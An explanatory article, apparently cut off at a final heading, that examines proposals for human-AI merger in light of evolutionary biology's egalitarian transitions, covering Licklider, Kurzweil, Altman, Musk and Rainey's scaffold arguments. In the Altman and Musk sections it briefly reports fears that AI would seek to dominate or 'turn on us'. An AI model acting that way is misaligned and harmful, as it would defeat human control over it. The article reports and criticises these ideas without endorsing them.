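# Human-AI merger and symbiosis as an egalitarian evolutionary transition

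## What an egalitarian transition is

An egalitarian transition is an evolutionary change in which unrelated organisms that once reproduced separately become parts of one larger organism that reproduces as a whole. The standard example is the eukaryotic cell, the kind of cell with a nucleus that makes up all animals, plants and fungi. It began about two billion years ago, when one microbe took in another. The descendants of the microbe inside became mitochondria, the structures that supply the cell with most of its energy.

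In evolutionary biology, an egalitarian transition is a union of unlike partners. The term has entered the debate about artificial intelligence because some technologists hope that people will merge with AI before it surpasses them. The evolutionary biologist Rainey (2023) argued in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that people and AI devices could go through such a transition. Biologists apply strict criteria, though, and many close partnerships in nature have never met them.

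### Partnerships and organisms

The word "merger" covers several relationships that biologists distinguish. *Symbiosis* means two unlike organisms living in close, lasting association, whether or not both benefit, so people and head lice qualify. A *mutualism* is a symbiosis from which both partners gain. For example, peas and other legumes house soil bacteria called rhizobia, which supply the plant with nitrogen and get food in return. Most partnerships bring some harm and some benefit, so the label depends on the balance. *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* defines a mutualist as a symbiont that does its host more good than harm, and a parasite as the reverse. Lineages have evolved from parasitism to mutualism and the other way around.

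*Endosymbiosis* is a symbiosis in which one partner lives inside the other, as *Buchnera* bacteria live inside aphids. The term describes only where the partner lives, so the internal partner may be a parasite. A *transition in individuality* is a change in what reproduces. Units that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces and undergoes selection as a whole, as happened in the origin of the eukaryotic cell.

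*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for such a transition. The former individuals must have become mutually dependent, so that they can replicate only as part of the larger unit. They must also have so little conflict left among them that a biologist can treat the whole as a single organism. Legumes and rhizobia meet neither condition, since the plants can grow and reproduce without the bacteria, and selection still favours bacteria that take the plant's food but provide little nitrogen in return. People and their gut microbes also meet neither condition.

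Meeting one condition is not enough. *Melipona* bees cannot reproduce outside their colonies, yet between 5 and 14 per cent of individuals compete wastefully to become queens. Some social aphids have almost no internal conflict, but they can still breed if an experimenter removes their soldiers. Aphids with the *Buchnera* they carry do qualify, as do leaf-cutter ants with the fungus they farm. The fungus grows in a garden outside the ants' bodies, which shows that partners can become one unit without one living inside the other.

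West and colleagues count the members of a group as dependent on each other only if breaking up that particular, defined group would stop them from replicating. They keep the definition this narrow because a male lion also needs a lioness, zebras to eat and grass to feed the zebras, yet the savannah is not considered an organism.

### When a pair counts as a unit of selection

The wider theory goes back to John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, whose 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution* explained the growth of biological complexity as a short series of such steps. Genes joined into genomes, simple cells into eukaryotic cells, and eukaryotic cells into many-celled bodies. The book also counted changes in how living things store and transmit information, such as the genetic code and human language. *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) kept both kinds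 of transition and still listed societies with language as a major transition. West and colleagues leave language out, and their table lists human societies as failing both conditions.

The disagreement matters for anything built on information technology. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* that a new inheritance system and a new level of individual often, but not always, arrive together. Writing changed how people pass on knowledge without combining writers and books into a new individual, and a machine could do the same without becoming part of one.

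The usual test starts from the conditions for natural selection. Lewontin (1970), in *The units of selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. The principles don't restrict what counts as an individual, so anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its characteristics can be a unit of selection, whether it is a gene, a cell or a beehive.

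A pair can be one too, if it meets the conditions *as a pair*. An aphid and its *Buchnera* bacteria are an example. These pairs differ because both aphid lines and bacterial lines differ, and some combinations work better than others. When the aphid has young and her bacteria pass into them, the pair has produced more pairs. The daughters' bacteria descend from the mother's, so a good combination recurs in the next generation, and selection can favour it over others.

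Certain squid and the luminous bacteria that camouflage them are harder to count as an egalitarian transition. A squid with an excellent strain may leave more young, but the young pick up their bacteria from their surroundings, so the successful combination breaks up. Selection continues to improve the squid and change the bacteria, but the two don't form a joint lineage that it could act on.

Rainey stresses that pairs do not get these properties automatically. Reproduction is a complicated trait, and selection is the natural explanation for such traits. But selection among pairs cannot begin until pairs reproduce, so using it to explain their reproduction assumes what needs explaining. Rainey's solution is a *scaffold*, an outside condition or rule that makes a group vary, reproduce and inherit as a unit before it can do so by itself.

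### Relatives and strangers

In 1997 the biologist David Queller split evolutionary transitions into two types. In a *fraternal* transition the partners are relatives, as when dividing cells stayed together and formed bodies. They benefit at first from being more numerous, and specialised roles evolve later. In an *egalitarian* transition the partners are unrelated and already different, so each can supply something the other lacks from the start. The eukaryotic cell arose this way, as did the chromosome, which *Evolutionary Connectionism* describes as a union of previously unrelated lineages.

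Hamilton's rule explains why help evolves more easily between relatives than between strangers. Selection can favour helping when *rB* − *C* > 0, where *C* is the reduction in the helper's reproduction, *B* the increase in the recipient's, and *r* their genetic relatedness. The cells of a body are clones, so *r* is 1. A skin cell leaves no descendants beyond the body, but helping the eggs or sperm passes on its genes equally well because they carry the same ones. West and colleagues found that obligate many-celled life has evolved only where daughter cells stick together after dividing. Slime moulds can form a body from cells that gather from separate places, but they have never come to depend on having one.

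The relatedness *r* between an archaeon and a bacterium is effectively zero. The term *rB* therefore disappears, and selection cannot favor a sacrifice through shared genes, however much the partner benefits. The benefit has to return to the helper's own lineage by some other route. The central problem of an egalitarian transition is that the partners have separate *evolutionary interests*, meaning whatever raises each lineage's reproductive success, and something has to make one lineage's success depend on the other's.

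Szathmáry calls the solution "fairness in reproduction", which plays the role that kinship plays among relatives. The chromosome is an example. Separate genes inside an early cell could compete to copy themselves fastest, at the cell's expense. Genes joined on one strand are copied together, so none can copy itself faster than the rest. Szathmáry reports that in models, this advantage and a more reliable supply of every gene to each daughter cell are together enough to spread chromosomes, even though a longer strand copies more slowly.

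### How the eukaryotic cell arose

The idea that mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria dates from the early twentieth century. Lynn Margulis revived it in the 1960s, and comparisons of ribosomal RNA, a molecule found in every cell, later confirmed it. Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026) call the descent from the alphaproteobacteria, a group of bacteria, "indisputable" in *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*. Biologists took much longer to identify the host cell.

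*Asgard archaea* (Schleper and Rodrigues-Oliveira, 2026) covers this part of the story. Archaea are single-celled organisms that, like bacteria, lack a nucleus, but they form a separate branch of life. In 2015 researchers assembled genomes from deep-sea sediment near Loki's Castle, a field of hydrothermal vents in the Atlantic, and found archaea with many genes previously known only from eukaryotes. These were the first Asgard archaea discovered, and the Asgard archaea are now the leading candidate for the group the host came from. A Japanese team reported the first laboratory culture in 2020. Its cells were small spheres with long, sometimes branching arms, and in several recent models, such arms surrounded the bacterium and eventually enclosed it.

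Researchers don't yet know what brought the partners together. Under the hydrogen hypothesis, the bacterium gave off hydrogen that the host could use. In the Ox-Tox model, the bacterium consumed oxygen that would have poisoned the host. A third proposal involves two kinds of bacteria and an archaeon. Membranes pose a further problem, because eukaryotes have the bacterial type, so an archaeal host must have replaced its own at some stage.

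Rainey (2023), in an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research*, gives a likely order of events: a loose association, then a long period in which the two lineages evolved against each other, and then engulfment, after which they "came to replicate as one". The early conflict is inferred, and rival models differ over how much each side gained at the start. The last step makes this a transition in individuality because once host and bacterium reproduced together, selection could act on the combination.

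The two partners did not contribute equally. Tobiasson and colleagues traced the ancestry of core genes that were probably present in the last common ancestor of all eukaryotes. In the best-supported set, Asgard archaea accounted for half of the total statistical weight. Alphaproteobacteria contributed much less, mostly in the machinery of energy production. The partners did not end up as equals either. *Origin and evolution of mitochondrial inner membrane composition* reports that the mitochondrion's own DNA still encodes about 1 per cent of mitochondrial proteins, and Rainey describes mitochondria as "in essence, subservient" to the cell.

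A transition is called "egalitarian" because the partners enter it as separate lineages, each with its own reproduction to protect. They need not end up equal, and one partner can be left with nearly all the genes.

### Why the route to the next host matters

A symbiont can pass from a host to that host's offspring (*vertical transmission*) or spread between unrelated hosts (*horizontal transmission*). A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the mix of the two matters so much.

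Suppose a bacterium reaches its next host vertically with probability *v*, and horizontally otherwise. A mutation appears that harms the host. It cuts the host's output of offspring by a fraction *c*, and vertical transmission with it, but it raises the bacterium's horizontal spread by a fraction *b*. If an ordinary bacterium's success is 1, the mutant's is

*v*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *v*)(1 + *b*) = 1 + (1 − *v*)*b* − *vc*.

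The mutation therefore gives a net benefit when (1 − *v*)*b* exceeds *vc*, that is, when *v* is below *b*/(*b* + *c*). With *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.1, this threshold is two-thirds.

| Chance of vertical transmission (*v*) | Gain from horizontal spread | Loss through the host | Net effect on the bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| 2/3 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.07 |
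| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Mostly vertical transmission does not guarantee that selection will protect the host. If the mutation raised horizontal spread by 0.9 instead of 0.2, selection would favor it at any *v* below 0.9. Selection works against harming the host's reproduction at every value of *b* only if horizontal transmission stops completely. Even then, a mutation that made the host's life worse without lowering its fertility would not reduce the bacterium's transmission.

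Experiments and comparisons between species broadly fit this picture. In *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, Herrera, Schuster and colleagues (2020) found that bacteria living inside amoebae evolved to become more infectious and more harmful when they had to reach new hosts to survive. West and colleagues note that, across a range of bacterial lineages, the shift from parasite to mutualist goes along with the loss of horizontal transmission.

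However, the calculation assumes a single strain of symbiont, so it leaves out competition inside the host. With two strains, one can gain by outgrowing the other and making up more of the symbionts passed to the host's offspring, even if this weakens the host and all transmission is vertical. *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts* suggests that this omission is serious. In its models, the relatedness of the symbionts sharing a host largely determined how much they helped it, and the route of transmission mattered mainly through its effect on relatedness. A host is safest when its symbionts are clonal and can spread only to its offspring.

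Hosts can also police their partners. Legumes send more resources to the rhizobia that cooperate more, and squid get rid of bacteria that fail to glow. Such sanctions reduce *b* in the calculation. They can sustain cooperation among symbionts that spread horizontally, but West and colleagues doubt that sanctions suppress competition enough to produce a full transition.

Horizontal spread does not always harm the host. In *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits*, Shapiro and Turner (2014) modelled cases in which horizontal spread and the benefit to the host rise together, for instance because hosts choose the more helpful partners or because the symbiont feeds on the host's waste. In these cases *c* is negative, more opportunity for horizontal transmission can favour mutualism, and vertical transmission can even hinder it. It is less clear how these forces combine to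 remove conflict altogether. West and colleagues wrote in 2015 that biology still lacked a formal theory of when that happens between species.

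## The case for merging: Licklider, Kurzweil, Altman and Musk

The best-known proposals for joining people to machines focus on thinking and control. None explains how a human and an AI would reproduce as a unit, so by the biologists' criteria they describe a symbiosis, at least at first. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, wanted a partnership to make scientists more productive. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a merger as the next step in the growth of intelligence. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who helped found the AI company OpenAI, have argued for a merger as a defence against AI.

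### Licklider's partnership

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) opens with the fig tree and the fig wasp, which depend on each other, the tree for pollination and the wasp for food. Licklider hoped that human brains and computers would also become very tightly coupled, and would together think as no human brain ever had.

For evidence, Licklider kept track of what he did during working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs that he could then interpret at a glance. When he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise, he found that no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting the figures before he could read off the answer in a few seconds. He also noticed that he chose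 problems largely by how much clerical work they involved. One man is a small sample, as Licklider admitted, but his argument requires only that much intellectual work is routine and that machines do routine work better.

In Licklider's division of labour, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, judge results and handle situations too unlikely for anyone to have programmed for. Computers would test the hypotheses against data, run simulations, draw graphs and sometimes suggest a course of action. Their differences would make people and computers useful to each other, as is also true of unrelated organisms at the start of an egalitarian transition.

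Licklider considered two kinds of close pairing between people and machines too one-sided to be a symbiosis. In the first, a tool merely extended someone's arm or eye. In the opposite arrangement, which he already saw in large computerised control systems, the remaining human operators did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. Those operators, he wrote, were "there more to help than to be helped".

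Nothing in Licklider's plan keeps people out of that position permanently. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded to AI enthusiasts that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves until 1980. That left about five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He thought those years would be the most creative in human history, which made the partnership worth building even if it didn't last.

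### Kurzweil's hybrid mind

Kurzweil proposes a permanent union in which the machine becomes part of the person. In an interview with WNYC Studios some years ago, he described robots the size of blood cells that would, in the 2030s, enter the brain through the bloodstream, interact with its neurons and connect them to the internet. By 2045, he said, the intelligence of the "human/machine civilization" would have grown a billionfold, a change he calls the singularity. He kept the 2045 date in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). He argued that the brain's size is limited, while the computing power available over the internet grows every year, and that a phone is a slow way to reach it. With a wireless link, answers would appear in a person's mind.

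Kurzweil told WNYC Studios that the non-biological portion of human intelligence "will predominate", which follows arithmetically if his assumptions hold. Suppose the biological and non-biological portions are equal in some year, after which the biological portion stays constant and the non-biological portion doubles annually. Ten years later, the non-biological portion is 1,024 times as large as the biological portion, which makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

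In Kurzweil's account, merging protects people because they are the ones who become more capable. He regards tools as part of who people are, so a person whose thinking happens mostly in a data centre has gained abilities and lost nothing to a rival. But his forecast of greater capacity doesn't establish which part of the merged person sets the goals. A small part can steer a large one, as a pilot steers an airliner, though it needs a way to do so. When Science Friday's interviewer asked whether AI would take over, Kurzweil answered "yes and no" and pointed to safety guidelines and companies' fear of legal liability, which would be equally effective with or without a merger.

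In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a Californian startup. The company wants people to inhale nanoparticles that would travel from the nose to the brain. A cap containing magnetic coils would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. Kurzweil said the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain. Any product is years away. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice, and that the cap it showed was a non-working mock-up.

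### Altman's argument from conflict

Altman, who runs OpenAI, made his case in a blog post of 2017. Altman, in *The Merge*, starts from the premise that superhuman AI will arrive, because science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow. He then argues that two species will come into conflict if both want something that only one can have, in this case dominance of the planet. A merge would put humans and AI on one team, whose members care about each other's well-being. The alternative is that humans serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade into a side branch of evolution. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

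Biologists would recognise Altman's starting point but have more trouble with merging as the remedy, because he does not say what would make each partner's success depend on the other's. He leaves it to people to "figure out what a successful merge looks like". He also assumes without argument that an AI would want to dominate.

In a 2017 post, Altman wrote that the merge could involve electrodes in the brain, or that people could just become close friends with a chatbot. He thought it had already been under way for a few years, because phones were directing what people did, social media feeds were determining how they felt, and people were improving the software that influenced them. These are odd examples for a hopeful plan, because in each of them the software shapes what people want. Altman admitted that he had become extremely addicted to the internet before he made an effort to resist.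 He called for a better merge than the existing one, which he thought would take worldwide coordination.

Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity. The company is developing brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a computer, and intends to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced in January that OpenAI was joining the company's first funding round. Merge Labs raised $252 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). OpenAI expects these interfaces to rely on AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. AI would therefore be part of the link as well as what the link connects to, and it would have to guess what the user wanted when the signal was unclear.

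Altman's public language has become milder. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, finds this statement hard to reconcile with Altman's 2017 post, in which humanity either merges with AI or fades away.

### Musk and the speed of the link

Musk has given the most detailed account of how a merger would protect people. He founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, and Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* published his reasons the next year, as he explained them to the blogger Tim Urban. Musk argued that AI will vastly surpass human abilities and that people communicate with computers far too slowly, for instance by typing with two thumbs on a phone. He said that the slower the communication, the more separate the AI remains and "the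 more likely it is to turn on us". A fast enough implant would make the AI a third layer of the brain, on top of the limbic system, which handles emotions and drives, and the cortex, which does most of the reasoning. People would then experience the AI's ideas as their own.

Musk reasoned that AI tied to the will of a very large number of people would bring about what many people want. He imagined "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" making decisions together, with so many enhanced people that no one of them could overpower the rest.

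Much of the plan's appeal comes from a comparison with the brain's existing layers. The cortex is far more intelligent than the limbic system, yet much of what it does serves limbic drives such as hunger, so perhaps an even more intelligent layer would serve both. But the cortex and the limbic system have no separate evolutionary interests, because they grow from the same genome and can leave descendants only through the same body, whereas an AI that a company builds and updates has no such tie to its user.

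Musk has made modest claims about what merging would achieve. When Urban objected that a computer would still think much faster than a person, Musk replied that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct". He even called life as an AI's house cat a good outcome. At Neuralink's launch event in 2019, he said the company's purpose was to cure important diseases and ultimately to secure humanity's future "relative to AI", as Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) reported. He also said there that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that with an interface they would have "the option to go along for the ride", as quoted in *Wiring the Brain for AI*. That would be safer than being left behind, but it would not give people control over where AI goes.

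His plan works only if many people have the implant. Musk told the 2019 audience that it would not be mandatory, according to Inverse's *Neuralink*, and he told Urban that everyone who wanted one could have one. Torres expects rich technologists to keep the merge for themselves. That is a judgement about their character, and nobody yet knows what such a device would cost. If Torres is right, the plan loses the safeguard of many enhanced people checking one another. But if implants were widely adopted, they would hardly be optional if people without one couldn't compete. Bloomberg reports that investors already foresee people feeling "perhaps compelled" to augment their brains.

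Musk did not want digital superintelligence to get too far ahead of the interface. In 2017 he thought that people without disabilities could be using the interface in about eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027, depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked in patients. The first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. An accident had paralysed him from the neck down, and he had been using a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. Vance's magazine story *The Merge*, which has the same title as Altman's post, describes how Arbaugh can now move a cursor by thinking.

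On the last day of 2025, Musk promised high-volume production and almost entirely automated surgery in 2026, as reported in Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production'*. In November 2026, Neuralink said that more than 30 people had taken part in its studies and that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, notes that the implant remains investigational. It detects the movements a person intends and turns them into computer commands. This is valuable to someone who cannot move, but it is far from a third layer of the brain, and AI has improved much faster than implants have.

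### Whether a faster link would help

Musk's argument assumes that the connection is the bottleneck. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister think that the bottleneck is the brain. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human perception, thought and action all run at roughly 10 bits per second, where one bit is the information in the answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question. An advanced typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. With five characters to a word, and only about one bit to a character because English is so predictable, the rate is

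2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

The figure is about the same when little movement is needed, so slow fingers don't explain it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a contestant studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The study phase requires little movement, and one record-holder finished it in about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the contestant took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures from laboratories, memory contests and video games.

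| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft at a professional level | 10 |
| Inspecting a cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

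The highest rates are several times 10 bits per second, so that figure is a rough average. But the difference between 10 and 50 hardly matters compared with the roughly one billion bits per second that the senses gather.

An implant could still be faster than typing on a phone. By the same calculation, someone who types 40 words a minute on a phone sends about 3.3 bits per second, so a link running at 10 bits per second would triple that rate, but Musk hoped for an improvement of orders of magnitude. Meister says in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that Musk could communicate with a computer no faster through a brain link than over a telephone.

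One reply is that the estimate leaves out much of what brains do. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that unconscious processes such as walking might show much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, accepts the low rate but still defends fast interfaces. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a short number plate. He also imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball at the left hoop on seeing a cat and at the right hoop on seeing a dog. Each decision carries one bit, but a player who only told a robot "left" or "right" would miss the experience of playing.

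Angle has a commercial interest in high-bandwidth implants, but he gives good reasons to build them for people who have lost sight or movement. Those reasons lend little support to Musk's argument, which is about how fast a person can direct an AI. Musk warned that an AI would "go by itself" if people were too slow to talk to, and if Zheng and Meister are right, people will be too slow even with a perfect implant.

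Steering an AI does not take many bits, however. Ten bits per second is enough to pick one option out of about a thousand every second, and a person can state a goal and leave the machine to work out the steps. In 1960, Licklider observed that people give each other goals but give computers exact instructions, and he expected computers to learn to work from goals too. A person who gives an AI a goal has to trust it to understand the goal and pursue it faithfully. A faster link does not make the AI trustworthy, and a person could use a keyboard to give goals to a trustworthy AI.

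### Whether the person survives

The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that the user would necessarily survive to benefit, even if the link works and the AI is faithful. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) prints her objection beside a statement by Kurzweil. Schneider grants, for the sake of argument, that microchips could replace the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness and leave consciousness intact. But she argues that after too many changes the person who remains may be someone else, so people who enhance themselves might end their own lives without knowing it.

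Kurzweil expects the merger to be gradual. He told WNYC Studios that it would come in thousands of little steps, each a new product that works slightly better than the last, and that people would remain "very much human". He said humans have extended themselves with tools ever since someone picked up a stick to reach a higher branch.

Gradual change gives some reason to think that a person would survive merging. A woman of sixty shares few opinions and not many memories with the six-year-old she once was, and nobody thinks the child has died. But Schneider's worry is about the total change, and a long series of harmless steps can still add up to a large one. A successor could also be "very much human" and still be a different person. Asking the people who had merged wouldn't help, because someone with all the old memories would report having survived, whether or not that was true.

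The objection becomes more serious as more of the person changes. Arbaugh's implant replaces a mouth stick and poses no obvious threat to his identity. The mind Kurzweil predicts for 2045, which would do most of its thinking outside the brain, is a much harder case. Uploading is harder still, because no part of the biological brain would remain in use. According to Torres, Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded.

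Evolution could proceed whichever of them is right, because a composite (a human and an AI system treated as one candidate unit of selection) could spread even if the people who entered it did not survive as themselves.

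## The argument that humans could become the subordinate partner

Rainey has described how a human-AI composite could form and why people might not end up in charge of it. If natural selection came to act on humans and AI as one unit, it would favour whatever made the unit reproduce, and people could lose much of their independence as a result. In 2023 Rainey called transitions of this kind "likely". He has since become more careful, and the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), which introduced his latest paper, says the paper "does not predict that this will happen".

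### How a scaffold works

Rainey's simplest example of a scaffold is a pond with reeds. The cells in the pond need oxygen, which is plentiful only at the surface, and they can stay there only by clinging to a reed. One cell settles on each reed, and its descendants form a mat. Mats eventually become too heavy and sink, and cells from a surviving mat colonise the empty reed. The cells have not evolved a way to reproduce as a group, but the spacing of the reeds makes the mats behave as if they had. Cells that grow slowly and make a durable mat can therefore do better in the long run than cells that grow fast and sink theirs.

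Rainey reports a laboratory experiment in which Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell applied the same idea to a community of two partners. They used two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in a fluorescent protein, which made one strain red and the other green. They put equal mixtures, which looked yellow, into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the 60 communities and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new wells. The other 30 communities died out. In one version they chose the 30 at random, and in the other they chose the communities closest to an even mix.

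After 35 cycles of random choice, green cells had taken over every community because they grew faster. When the experimenters chose communities by colour instead, mixed communities persisted. Green cells still grew faster, but communities they overran left no descendants.

Chance helped too. If a well is half green, the green share in a sample of 100 cells has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

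or five percentage points. Some samples therefore start with extra red cells, and after two days of faster green growth these can end up closest to an even mix.

The experiment shows that an outside rule can keep two partners together even when one would otherwise displace the other. It does not show the partners evolving to stay together without the rule. Rainey relies on mathematical models for that step. In these models, the two types evolve interactions that restore the parent community's ratio, and offspring communities still resemble their parents after the rule is removed. The red and green strains in the experiment also stood in for unlike partners but were nearly identical.

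The bacterial experiment cannot show how people would respond to a comparable rule. The experimenters chose the goal and eliminated half the communities every two days, control that no government has over families. The 35 cycles also took only ten weeks, whereas 35 human generations of 25 years each would take 875 years.

### A rule for copying AI

Rainey's proposed scaffold for humans is a law requiring everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs onto the devices their children receive. Devices would differ because each learns from its user, and they could affect how many children people have, for instance by influencing their health or choice of partner. Copying would make a child's AI resemble the parent's without anyone needing to build AI into human genes. Human-AI pairs would then meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.

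Something like this already happens when parents hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions. Rainey thinks copying from only one parent would probably work best, as it does for mitochondria, because combining both parents' copies could cause harmful conflicts between the two versions.

The AI would depend on its human from the start, but the human would not at first depend fully on the AI. Rainey expects selection to change that rapidly. For example, if every person had an AI that performed some vital task, a mutation that weakened people's own ability to perform it would no longer reduce their number of children, and it could spread. Their descendants could inherit this loss, unlike a decline in map-reading from lack of practice, which a person can reverse.

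A calculation with invented numbers suggests that "rapidly" is optimistic, at least for genetic change. Suppose that AI passes from mother to child, and that women with version A average 2.1 children while women with version B average 2.0. The ratio of A to B then grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation. If the two versions start out equally common, the ratio after 35 generations is

1.05³⁵ ≈ 5.5,

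so about 85 per cent of people have version A. Selection has done its work, but it has taken nearly nine centuries.

For all that time, each family's AI would have to remain distinct from other families' AI. Today's AI does not reproduce with its users, and a company can replace the model behind millions of accounts in a day. After such a replacement, a child's AI resembles everyone else's current AI more than it resembles the AI the child's parents used at the same age. Rainey's rule could preserve what a device had learned about a family, but selection could act on that information only if it still affected how many children people had.

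Rainey also considers the objection that AI is nothing special, because hammers coevolve with their users too. People improve hammers, hammers affect how well people live, and each generation passes on the design. He accepts most of the comparison, and even allows that other objects could form composites with people. But he answers that AI can learn from a person and respond immediately, so the two can adapt to each other much faster. That is a good reason to expect stronger effects from AI, but faster adaptation doesn't provide inheritance. A highly responsive AI that everyone rents from the same company, for example, would form no family lines.

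### AI at the centre

In 2025 Rainey and another evolutionary biologist, Michael Hochberg, published an opinion piece in the journal *PNAS* that described a different kind of AI. In its opening paragraphs, which Bownds (2025) reprinted in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, they imagine a single system spread throughout society, "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". It would advise people, mediate between them and learn from them, and would probably modify its own code in response.

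Rainey and Hochberg suggested that such an AI could become the information centre of a new individual, coordinating people's behaviour, memory and decisions, while humans supplied reproduction, energy and bodies. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists among the early signs AI's influence on people's careers and choice of partner, and their growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. Of these, partner choice comes closest to what the theory requires, because it affects which children are born, but a dating app does not itself reproduce when it introduces two parents.

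Hochberg said that a transition would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many earlier ones had involved a loss of autonomy and had produced more complex and stable organisation. However, that stability would belong to the whole, which can be stable and still be bad for its parts. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), the two biologists thought it hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive, and wanted people to steer it in a way that preserves human agency.

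They also pointed out a limit to their analogy. The ancestors of the eukaryotic cell were two independently reproducing lineages, whereas AI arose within human culture, as agriculture and language did. A union with today's AI would therefore not strictly be an egalitarian transition.

### Three routes

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) tries to close this gap. In an autogenic transition, a lineage produces a new component itself and later comes to reproduce together with it. Nobody has observed a clear case that joined unlike partners, but transmissible cancers show that a new lineage can begin inside an existing organism. The contagious facial tumours of Tasmanian devils began as devils' own body cells and now spread between animals as populations that evolve separately. These tumours harm their hosts, but Rainey suggests that a lineage that began inside its host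 could instead become part of the host's life cycle.

He describes three ways in which humans and AI might become a unit.

| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Does the human-AI composite reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI, which developers keep retraining | No | No, but the AI could act as a scaffold |
| Replicating AI, which forms its own evolving lineages | Yes | Yes, if the lineages become reliably coupled to humans |
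| Inherited AI, which children receive as part of their upbringing | Yes, when families copy it | Yes |

Rainey acknowledges that current language models broadly fit the description of persistent AI. The society-wide system he and Hochberg imagined also fits it. Such a system could greatly change which people have children. But if one AI serves a whole society, there is only one composite, and natural selection needs a population of them. Rainey's boundary case is a society whose institutions allow people to reproduce only in conjunction with a particular AI. That restriction would move the society closer to a transition.

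Replicating AI would be the closest match to the origin of the eukaryotic cell. It would also reintroduce the central problem of egalitarian transitions, because an AI lineage would have its own evolutionary interests and might benefit from spreading in ways that harm people. Rainey expects that people would need to sanction such lineages or choose among them to keep them cooperative, as legumes do with rhizobia.

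Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition, with the device-copying law as his example. Children learn language partly from their parents too, and people depend on it heavily, yet Rainey lists it among the innovations that changed human evolution without creating a new individual. One likely reason is that children also learn from neighbours and schoolmates, so a successful family's way of speaking doesn't stay in the family. To create a new individual, inherited AI would have to follow family lines more closely than language does, and commercial AI currently follows them less closely.

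### Could businesses reproduce?

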